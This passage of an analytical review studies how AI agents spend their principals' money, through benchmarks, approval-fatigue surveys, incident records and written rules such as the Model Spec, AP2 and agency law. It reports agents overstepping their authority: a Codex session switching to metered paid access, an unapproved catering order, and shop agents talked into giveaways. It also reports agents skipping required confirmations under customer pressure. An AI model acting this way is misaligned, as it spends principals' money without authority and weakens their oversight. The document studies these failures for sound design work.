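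The paper also scores the attention that each question takes:

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

A language model rates how easy each question is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how worthwhile it is (v, from 0 to 10). A question gets a high v only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. If r is 18, the penalty is 1.2 for a question with a v of 9 and 1.9 for one with a v of 2.

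Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Ratings of how worthwhile the questions were predicted their judgments almost as well on their own, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. People apparently mind pointless questions more than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, so they didn't experience the interruptions.

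| Cap | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

Agents with a cap kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but this understates the loss because they could earn much of the reward without asking anything. Without a cap, questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points on a 100-point scale per unit of attention. A principal who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention should prefer the cap of three.

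Models also differed in how much they gained per question. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A principal whose assistant asks well would therefore lose much more from a cap of one question.

The paper also tested a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, but the gate didn't reduce attention cost. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the gate estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the result. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. This check removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions and 5% of the most worthwhile. But in the shopping tasks, it sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for preferences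 the user had already stated.

The principal's attention is also a consumable resource, and a cap on questions limits how much of it the assistant can use. Suppose the assistant has one question left. Asking it now is worth 5, but there is a 40% chance of a later purchase where asking would be worth 15. Saving the question has an expected value of 6, so the assistant should save it.

The scoring could discourage questions about what the principal might want later. An assistant can finish sorting emails without knowing whether its principal needs the same credits on Thursday, so a judge might decide that the task doesn't need the answer and give the question a low v. When this measure is used for spending decisions, protecting later uses should count as part of the task. The cap exempts confirmations that a company's policy requires, although these take the principal's attention too.

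### Holding back from high-stakes actions

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. They built an automated system that generated 263 pairs of tasks for simulated services such as banks and booking systems. The agent should complete the task in one version of each pair, while the other version has one change that makes completing it wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

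One of the eight categories covers high-stakes, irreversible actions where nothing suggests that the user has considered the consequences, such as posting her salary to a company chat. The correct response is to point out the risk and ask for confirmation. The 17 models averaged about 36% in this category. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 53.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst with 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.1%, but when it could complete the safe version, it held back on the risky one 77.5% of the time. It therefore lost some points because it failed to complete the safe versions.

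Across all categories, the agents were hardly more cautious when an action would change something. On the versions where they should have stopped, they refused or asked in 63% of tasks that changed something and 62% of tasks that only produced information. Sometimes they acted before noticing the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three called a tool to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated balance was too low.

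The benchmark doesn't measure whether asking leads to a better outcome, because nobody replies to the agent. It also attaches no penalty to asking. Liu and colleagues note that their rules for when to stop are conventions, and a real company might set its own. A principal who does want to publish her salary may find a request for confirmation annoying.

### Simulated users and later wants

| Experiment | Who answers | Possible loss | Cost of asking |
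|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Simulated user | A wrong answer or unmet preferences | Long messages, or a tiny charge per question |
| Dong and colleagues | Simulated user | A wrong guess or purchase | Fixed charge |
| Gulati and colleagues | Scripted message or simulated user | Wasted actions and a failed task | None |
| *Ask Less, Ask Better* | Simulated user | A failed task or a poor purchase | 1 to 3 units, with a cap |
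| Liu and colleagues | Nobody | Simulated irreversible actions | None |

No experiment in the table risked real money, and none tested whether an agent would ask what its principal might want after the current task. The cooking preferences come closest, because a preference for non-dairy milk will probably last, but the agent needed them for the meal it was making.

The simulated users also generally knew what they wanted. A principal may not know whether she will need her credits next week, so an assistant trained on the simulated users could learn to expect an answer she doesn't have. A better test would include users who have plans, have no plans, or don't yet know. The agent would then have to learn when to ask and when to keep a reserve without asking.

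### Habitual approval

Simulated users can read every request carefully, but real people may start to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

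Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval. They describe stronger evidence from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

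*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

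Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a longer queue.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 reports about agents and files to automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. It also links 31 reports, some of them among those 80, to prompts that didn't explain what the action would do. A spending request such as "Continue with this purchase?" has the same fault if it leaves out the price, the remaining balance and what the principal could no longer afford.

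Asking less often can therefore protect a principal better. Suppose an assistant makes 100 purchases a month, and its principal would reject ten of them if she looked, saving $30 each time. If the assistant asks about all 100 and she reads 30% of the requests, she catches three bad purchases on average and saves $90. If it asks about only the 20 most doubtful, which include eight of the bad ones, and she reads 90% of the requests, she saves $216 on average. This works only if the assistant can tell which purchases are doubtful, and the AgentAbstain results are a reason to check that first.

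Another approach is to approve a larger unit of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan. It also reports Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a *sandbox*, a restricted workspace, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A small separate balance could serve the same purpose for spending, since the assistant could lose no more than that balance. The principal could then review only requests to exceed it.

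Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work well for a long programming job, but it prevents unwanted spending only if the principal interrupts before the agent pays.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tired principal has clicked yes to 50 purchases and stopped checking them, an assistant that learns from those clicks may conclude that she places little value on the money and stop asking her.

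## Deployed agents: incident records and case reports

People who use agents for real work usually learn about a spending mistake from a bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an agent ran up more model charges than its user intended. Users, companies and journalists have described other cases at greater length, mostly of agents that spent too much.

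### Sixty-three budget overruns

Khan started with popular agent-building projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults in it. Khan kept the projects that offered a spending or token limit, or had a fault report with a cost overrun in its title. Khan then searched the 21 remaining projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidate reports, and kept 110.

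Only 63 of the 110 reports are users' accounts of an actual overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken, 14 are requests for a limit, and 5 are borderline. Two people independently labelled the reports as fixed faults, unfixed faults, maintainers' statements or requests, and agreed on 89% of them. They agreed much less about causes, so the following counts, which cover all 110, are rough.

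The most common cause, with 27 reports, was a *retry loop*, in which an agent repeats a failing step. Each attempt may cost only a few cents, but nothing stops the agent from making thousands of them. In 22 reports, the main problem was that users couldn't properly see what the agent was spending.

Another 13 reports involve growing context. Many agents send everything they have read so far with each new call to the model. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps use 55,000 tokens in total and 100 steps use about 5 million. Without a discount for repeated text, a task with ten times as many steps therefore costs about 92 times as much.

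In 11 reports, an agent passed work to several helpers that shared a budget. Suppose $10 is left and three helpers each want to spend $6. If all three check the balance before any of them pays, each finds enough money, and together they spend $18. When Khan reproduced this fault, the helpers overspent in all 30 runs. When the program made them check and pay one at a time, they never overspent.

The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, which had got stuck repeatedly compressing the record of its own conversation.

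Khan doesn't estimate how often agents overspend, because the search selected projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, and nobody counted the runs that went well. The 63 cases could have come from ten thousand runs or a hundred million. Khan also checked 20 of the most popular agent projects without first filtering for cost problems, and found likely cases in 12 of them. That suggests the faults are widespread among projects, but a project with a million users counts even if only one of them had the problem. The data doesn't include products whose makers don't publish their code or fault reports.

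Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid. Fault reports would rarely include such a case, since nobody has a reason to complain when a limit works.

Most of these faults have little to do with whether to spend a resource now or save it for later. A retry loop that produces nothing wastes money even if the principal has little other use for the money, and an assistant can avoid such a loop without knowing anything about the principal's plans.

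### The Codex session that reached its limit

The Codex case is harder because the agent was doing useful work. The following is the developer's own account from *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). The developer, who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112, cites billing records and a transcript.

In July 2026, the developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit but no charge for each request. The developer instructed each session to keep working until it had finished its batch, and prohibited some actions, including using the ChatGPT website. The developer had no plan to use *metered usage*, a service billed by the amount used, so had not thought to forbid it, and the instructions didn't mention it.

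One session used up its allowance, and a notice offered the developer a choice between buying more credits and waiting until 25 July. The developer chose neither, but the work continued through metered, paid access that the developer's application normally used. On 19 July (UTC), this usage totaled 1,917 requests and about 62 million tokens, and cost roughly $453. Google also charged for part of the work, but the developer couldn't separate that amount from the application's normal use.

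The OpenAI account automatically bought more credit three times, for a total of $329. The developer had set a monthly spending limit of $600, with alerts at 80% and 100%, but July's bill came to $812.47. Without the $453, the bill would have been about $359. The developer concluded that the limit had served only as a warning and hadn't stopped the spending. A hard stop at $600 would have saved money, though it might also have cut off the application for the rest of the month.

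The developer had expected the session to stop. Claude Code, the developer's usual coding agent, had always asked before spending money or found a free alternative, and the developer had assumed all agents did the same. OpenAI's support team closed the developer's first request without compensating them. OpenAI staff later apologised on the forum, said they were reviewing the case and closed the thread, so the only explanation of what went wrong is still the developer's own.

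### Access to a paid service and authority to spend

An assistant has *access* to a paid service if it can use it, and *authority* to spend if its principal has allowed it to run up charges there. Someone replied on the forum that the Codex session had mistaken access to a billable account for authority to incur costs. The developer agreed, and added that they didn't mind an agent spending money but objected to it making the decision to spend.

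The instructions can be read either way. "Keep working until your assigned batch is complete" seems to favour continuing, and the list of prohibitions did not include metered usage. But principals can only prohibit what they have thought of, so an omission is weak evidence that they would approve. The notice about the limit was better evidence, because it left the developer to choose between paying and waiting.

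Billing had also changed from a subscription, under which another request added nothing to the developer's bill, to metered usage, under which a request cost about 24 cents on average. Approval to use as much of a fixed allowance as the job needs doesn't extend to a service that charges for every request.

A rough calculation also favours asking. The allowance would return on 25 July, so the $453 bought at most about six days. Suppose the agent thought finishing six days early was equally likely to be worth $900 or nothing to the developer. Carrying on without asking would lose $3 on average. Asking first would gain 0.5 × (900 − 453), or about $224, minus the value of the developer's attention and any delay in replying. Even if the agent had been sure of the $900, it would still have needed the developer's permission to incur a new kind of charge.

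Some users on the forum disagreed with the developer. One called the incident user error and compared the agent to someone who is asked to wash the dishes and lets himself in with the key under the rug. Another found the agent's inventiveness encouraging and thought the damage was limited. The developer accepted responsibility for the set-up, but also valued the habit behind the incident, since a good coding agent tries another way of connecting to GitHub when one fails. Those attempts are free, so an assistant can keep the habit and still stop when the next route would add a charge.

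Removing an agent's access to paid services would prevent this kind of bill even if the agent misreads its instructions, but it doesn't help a principal who wants her assistant to buy some things and not others. One reply proposed that such a principal approve a fixed amount for each task, in the hope that people would not click through the approval request as they do with repeated warnings.

### Repeated top-ups and a catering order

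Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had a similar bill for a different reason. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project before he left for two weeks in Europe. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data. Whenever the credit ran out, the account bought another $5, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on these purchases, and a poor connection kept him from checking on the agent.

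The bill came to just under $500 for about 100 purchases, and OpenAI gave no refund. Albergotti blamed himself for giving the agent too much control over his money. Codex, which had written the project's prompt, attributed the purchases to the agent taking that prompt too literally.

Spending is normally safer when a resource is easy to replenish, but in Albergotti's case easy replenishment prevented an empty balance, the only thing that would have stopped the loop. An assistant should therefore distinguish between a top-up that pays for new progress and one that pays for another attempt at the same step. If the last $5 produced nothing new, the assistant should tell the principal before spending another $5.

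In a second case, an agent helping to organise a technology event in Manchester placed a £1,426 ($1,900) catering order without approval, and then lost its access to email. Three people oversaw the seven agents working on the event. Another of the agents disclosed the order when a Semafor reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions. This is thin evidence, since agents sometimes make things up, though the student behind the project told the reporter that the agents couldn't distinguish public conversations from private ones.

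The event may well have needed food, so the order could have been a sensible purchase that the agent had no authority to make. The organisers might still have wanted a cheaper caterer or a smaller order, and they could have said so in a minute. People plan event dinners well ahead, so there would usually be time to ask.

### Shops and a café run by agents

Agents that run shops make many purchases, so their records show more than one kind of mistake. The shops below had real customers, unlike the simulated business in Vending-Bench 2. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, a fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it.

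After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, other employees wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought many and priced them without research, often below what it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. The agent was authorised to buy stock and its customers wanted the product, but it lost money because it didn't compare the selling price with the cost.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes sales of more than $14,000 but no meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000, but this was a paper loss because the agent had not yet supplied the goods. After someone questioned whether the shop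 could afford its promotion, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

The credit sale shows that an assistant can use up its principal's resources without paying for anything. When it promises goods, it commits money that she will need later, but the bank balance doesn't fall until someone claims the goods. An assistant that checks only the balance would miss this, so it should subtract the cost of what it has promised before deciding how much it can spend.

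In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal let an agent run a kiosk in its newsroom for three weeks. Nearly 70 journalists could message it, and many tried to trick it. They persuaded it to stop charging for its stock, and it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", several bottles of wine and a live fish. By then the business had lost more than $1,000, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

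According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. The PlayStation 5 it ordered costs several times that, so either the limit failed to stop the order or someone else allowed it.

A second report on the office shop, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models with better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It couldn't pay for purchases itself, so it always had to check with a person first. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also upgraded the model and the instructions at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to human approval alone.

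Anthropic also tried having a second agent manage the first as its chief executive. The second agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. A copy of the assistant is therefore a poor substitute for the principal when the assistant is unsure about a purchase.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of supplies. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up the business. The agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs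 Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

A few of its purchases were attempts to plan ahead. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones were spoiling too quickly. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but the café used tomatoes only in fresh sandwiches, and a long-lasting stock has no option value if its owner will never want to use it.

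### What caused the spending, and whether it affected a later want

| Case | Main cause | Reported amount | Later want at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code user | Loop or fault | $235 in four days | None reported |
| Albergotti's top-ups | Loop or fault | Just under $500 | None reported |
| Codex session | Misread scope or deliberate choice | About $453 | Possibly the application's use of the same account |
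| Catering order | Misread scope or deliberate choice | £1,426 | None reported |
| Metal cubes | Poor purchase | Steepest fall in the shop's value | Other stock |
| Café supplies | Poor purchase | $106 in delivery fees, plus the goods | Later supplies |
| PlayStation 5 | Deliberate choice, after persuasion | Part of a loss of over $1,000 | Other stock |
| $50,000 of credit | Deliberate choice, after persuasion | $49,000 on paper | Goods the shop would owe |

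The Codex session clearly took a paid route, but the bill doesn't show whether it believed the developer would allow this. If the session misread its instructions, a clearer sentence should be enough to prevent a repeat. The developer's task templates now forbid metered services and tell the agent to record its progress and stop at a usage limit. If an agent spent money despite these instructions, the developer could rule out a gap in them and would have to restrict the agent's access instead.

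In most of these cases, the agent's spending limits the principal's later choices only in the general sense that money spent on one thing can't buy another. No principal in these cases comes back for a particular resource and finds that the agent has used it up. The anecdote about the student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget comes closer, because classmates presumably still had work to do.

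Anthropic's second report includes one case in which the agents knew what a customer would want later. An engineer asked the office shop to supply a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent acting as chief executive proposed fixing the price of 400 lb at $0.65 per pound, or $260, and settling any difference from the market price in January. If the market price had doubled by then, the shop would have owed the engineer $260. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. The agents had noticed what the engineer would want later, but not the risk they were taking on to supply it.

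### Agents that bought too little or too late

The clearest missed purchase comes from the first office shop. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which the agent could have bought online for $15. Even if delivery had cost $20, the shop would have made $65. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic later gave it a way to collect payment before ordering, which would have let it fill such an order without risking the shop's money.

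At the café, the agent bought too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' ordering deadlines on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A monthly total could hide both mistakes. If the café needed 20 loaves a day and the agent ordered 40 one day and none the next, the average would be right, but the café would waste 20 loaves the first day and have no sandwiches to sell the second.

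Andon Labs attributes the ordering problems to the agent forgetting earlier orders once they no longer fit in its working memory. If so, making the agent more cautious would not help, because it would buy fewer napkins but miss even more bread orders. It needs a reliable list of stock, pending orders and deadlines.

Khan's catalogue also contains two cases of limits that were too tight or that ended work badly. An official example for Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, failed because it hit its own default token limit. A maintainer of OpenAI's agent toolkit acknowledged that the toolkit had no good way to wrap up the work when an agent reached its maximum number of turns. The principal has then paid for most of a task and may get no usable result.

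A tool that prevents overspending can also block spending that a task needs. Khan tested a budget tool with a limit of about half a cent, too little for the task. The tool never overspent in 30 runs because it never started the task. Khan reports this as a refusal to operate, but a test that counted only overruns would have given the tool a perfect score.

### Why public records contain so few of these cases

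Needless hoarding rarely leaves a trace, so someone else usually has to notice it. People noticed the missed bread because baristas were waiting to make sandwiches, and the missed soft drink because a customer had put a price in writing.

Someone who was overcharged may also want a refund or a repair, but someone who suspects her assistant spent too little would first have to work out what spending more would have achieved.

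Incident databases are selective in a similar way. The café has an entry in the OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), which mentions operational inefficiencies but classifies the case on the grounds of workers' rights. The database would probably not include a café that had only run out of bread.

If people report some errors more often than others, the rarer error can look more common. Suppose agents overspend 1,000 times and hoard needlessly 5,000 times. If people report one overspend in 50 and one case of hoarding in 5,000, the public record will contain 20 overspends and one case of hoarding. A designer who relied on that record would make agents more cautious about spending, although hoarding was already five times as common as overspending.

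Many of the recorded cases also involve unusual principals. Albergotti is a journalist, the kiosk stood in a newsroom, and the catering order surfaced in a reporter's correspondence. Customers at every Andon Labs site tried to fool the agents several times a day. An ordinary principal's assistant rarely faces 70 colleagues urging it to buy something like a games console, so absurd purchases are probably less common elsewhere than in these shops. Less conspicuous mistakes may be underreported because they are less newsworthy.

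Assistants could supply some of the missing evidence. Whenever an assistant declines a purchase or chooses a cheaper option to save a resource, it could record the price, the benefit it expected to lose and what it was saving the resource for. It could add the outcome when the resource expires or the principal uses it. The shop owner with $50 of credit would then see both that $45 had lapsed and that the assistant had used the weaker model on her emails to save it.

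## Written rules: spending authority, mandates and an agent's duties

After the Codex session ran up its bill, the developer added a ban on metered services to every task template. AI companies, payment firms and legislators are also writing rules about what an agent may do with other people's money. Most of these rules cover whether an agent may spend, and few cover what it should leave unspent.

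A rule is evidence of what its author expects, but an assistant might not follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, acknowledges that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested how well agents follow a written rule requiring an airline's agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. With cooperative customers, an agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 always did so. When simulated customers told it to stop asking and just do it, it made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs. An agent using GPT-4.1 did the same in 13 of 50.

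In the first round of pressured Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Similarly, a principal who checks only whether a purchase was sensible would not notice that her assistant lacked permission to make it.

### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an assistant and its user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, within which the assistant may act and spend without asking again. The scope sets which goals the assistant may pursue, how much time or money it may use, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording it in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost (`max_cost`). Every scope must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

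In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account, but doesn't mention a budget. Before booking, the assistant proposes a total of $4,000 and asks for corrections. This settles the spending cap, but neither mentions what else the travel account may have to pay for.

The assistant must stay within the scope of its authority even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would substantially improve the result, the assistant must tell the user and seek approval. This gives some protection against needless hoarding. For example, an assistant with a $50 limit that could do a far better job for $70 should say so, so that the user can decide.

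OpenAI says an assistant should keep side effects to a minimum, and it counts purchases, handing work to another agent, and even generating tokens as side effects. Generating tokens may use the user's time and money, so an assistant that stays under its purchase limit can still overspend by thinking too long. But OpenAI also warns against defining an assistant's scope so narrowly that users must confirm trivial actions, since they may start approving everything out of habit.

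### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern other subjects, such as how models treat teenagers. A larger revision followed on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

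Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October 2026 version similar in philosophy and practice to an earlier one. However, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. A principal whose credits are about to lapse could therefore tell her assistant to spend them freely. OpenAI also added a note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an assistant with a $100 limit can't have a helper spend another $100 for it.

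Under the new version, a model may point out what a user might conclude on reflection, but must not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that is sure its principal would release a reserve still has to ask her. If she orders a purchase that the assistant thinks she will regret, it should warn her and then respect her decision.

The new section on context also limits what a model can infer from past approvals. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and that inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher authority. If a principal has written "keep $150", her assistant can't drop the reserve just because she has often spent freely. When an action is costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's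 example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution has no equivalent of the maximum-cost field and relies more on Claude's judgment about what the principal wants.

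Some of Anthropic's guidance for Claude applies to spending. The company compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within what others have authorised and takes care of the tools and access they have entrusted to him. Claude should also respect *background desiderata*, the standards a principal expects a result to meet without mentioning them. For example, a programmer usually wants new code in the language the project already uses. Being able to pay next week's bills seems to be such a standard for a business owner, but an assistant that looks only at the task could easily miss it.

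On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid stopping unnecessarily. Claude can send a question and continue with other work, or make a choice that someone can easily reverse. It should be more cautious before a destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. The same argument applies to spending the last of a balance if nobody can get the money back, even though this isn't destructive in the usual sense. Anthropic also says that excessive caution has real downsides, so an assistant can't justify every refusal to spend by calling it safe.

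### Splitting a budget among helpers

Both versions of the Model Spec restrict delegation, but a written restriction doesn't stop helpers from spending the same money twice, as in the fault Khan reproduced. Sikaroudi's Concordat, a software library for controlling agents, prevents this. When an agent hands over work, the library gives the helper an allowance and deducts the same amount from the parent agent's budget.

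Suppose an agent has $10 and three helpers. It gives them $4, $3 and $2, and keeps $1. If B is the original budget, b₀ is what the agent keeps and bᵢ is the allowance of helper i, then

b₀ + Σbᵢ = B.

Each helper can divide its own allowance further, but the total stays at $10. Concordat also prevents a helper from having an unlimited allowance of anything that is limited for its parent. Otherwise, an agent with a token limit could pass its work to a helper without one.

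An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could have given a helper −$5 and ended up with $15. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in the next version. Concordat still has no data on model prices, so the application that uses it has to report the dollars spent.

A principal who wants to protect a reserve should set it aside before the agent divides the rest among its helpers. If $4 of the $10 is for later, the agent and its helpers should get only $6 between them. Some of that money may go unused, as with separate allowances for employees, unless the program returns each helper's leftovers to the agent.

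### Payment mandates and disputed purchases

When an agent buys from an outside company, that company needs evidence that the principal agreed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to provide this evidence. AP2 uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and on what terms. The signature lets others check who approved the record and whether anyone has altered it.

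If the principal is present, she signs a *cart mandate* for specific items at a specific price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance, describing what she wants and conditions such as a price limit. In the first version of AP2, she could also restrict the merchants, require that the purchase be refundable and set an expiry time. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

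Suppose an importer signs an intent mandate for "a market report on Portuguese olive oil, up to $300". Her agent buys one for $280 that covers production but not prices. The mandate proves that she authorised a report at that cost, but not that this was the report she meant. A cart mandate would be better evidence, because she would have approved the actual report. Even then, she might have signed out of habit or without knowing that the purchase would empty her account.

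Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss in a dispute. It also doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. If the retailer followed the mandate but the agent misunderstood the request, the records may establish both facts, but the importer, the agent's provider and the retailer may still argue over the $280.

Luitel proposes that the provider first convert the principal's request into precise limits and ask her to approve them. Every company involved would then store the same reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limits before accepting payment. In his example, the shopper who had said not to buy would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and the system had blocked it. This approach would protect a reserve only if someone included the minimum balance among the limits and a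 company that could see the balance checked it.

### The duties of a human agent

Courts have long dealt with people who spend other people's money. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, summarised the US case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't a statute, but courts often rely on it. Four of the duties it describes bear directly on spending:

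- **Authority.** An agent must act only within the authority that the principal has given and follow her lawful instructions. His authority depends on what he reasonably believes she wants at the time he acts.
- **Care.** He must use the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances.
- **Information.** He must make a reasonable effort to tell her facts that he knows or should know, if he has reason to think she would want them or if they matter to his duties.
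- **Property.** He must keep her property separate from his own and from other people's, and account for what he receives and pays out.

Under the first duty, a fact the agent learns after receiving an instruction can change what he may do. Suppose a principal tells him on Monday to buy new office furniture, and on Tuesday he learns that she has lost her largest customer. The instruction hasn't changed, but he may no longer reasonably believe that she wants the furniture, so he should check with her. An agent can also err by not spending. If his job is to buy stock, leaving the money in the bank can breach his duty of diligence.

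These duties don't bind software itself, because only a person can be an agent under the Restatement. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. The principal may therefore have to bear the result of her assistant's purchase, though she may have a claim against the company that supplied the assistant. A company is a legal person, so one that agrees to manage her money could owe these duties itself, depending on the contract and on how courts view such services.

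Designers can still use the duties as a standard. An assistant can check a purchase against its instructions, compare it with other likely uses of the money and tell the principal what she would want to know. It can also record her balance separately from anyone else's.

### The AI AGENT Act

Congress is considering rules written for software. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It was still a bill when Luitel wrote about it in late August. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

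According to Luitel, the bill defines a *custodial user agent* as one that a user authorises to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority. But the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's request to the final purchase across every company involved.

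NIST has started work on agent identity and permission, but the first stage it proposed in February 2026 covers agents operating inside organisations. Coverage of personal assistants that buy from outside shops would have to come later. In any case, the provisions Luitel describes concern authority and records, so an assistant could satisfy them while spending money its principal would need the next day.

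### A purchase under the cap that uses the last of the reserve

Suppose the importer has $280 left in an account that her assistant manages. She has authorised purchases of up to $300 each and asks for a market report by Friday. A full report costs $280 and a shorter one costs $120, and neither is refundable. Past payments show that she also uses the account for customs charges, which arrive every few months without notice and have never exceeded $150. Topping up the account takes two days, during which the port would charge her for storage. She hasn't told the assistant to keep any money in reserve.

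| Rule | May the assistant buy the full report? | Guidance on keeping money for customs |
|---|---|---|
| $300 cap | Yes | None |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Yes, if the cap is the only limit | Avoid bad surprises and resolve costly uncertainty |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Not without stating its assumption or asking, if the purchase counts as costly | Don't treat a guess about her wishes as her decision |
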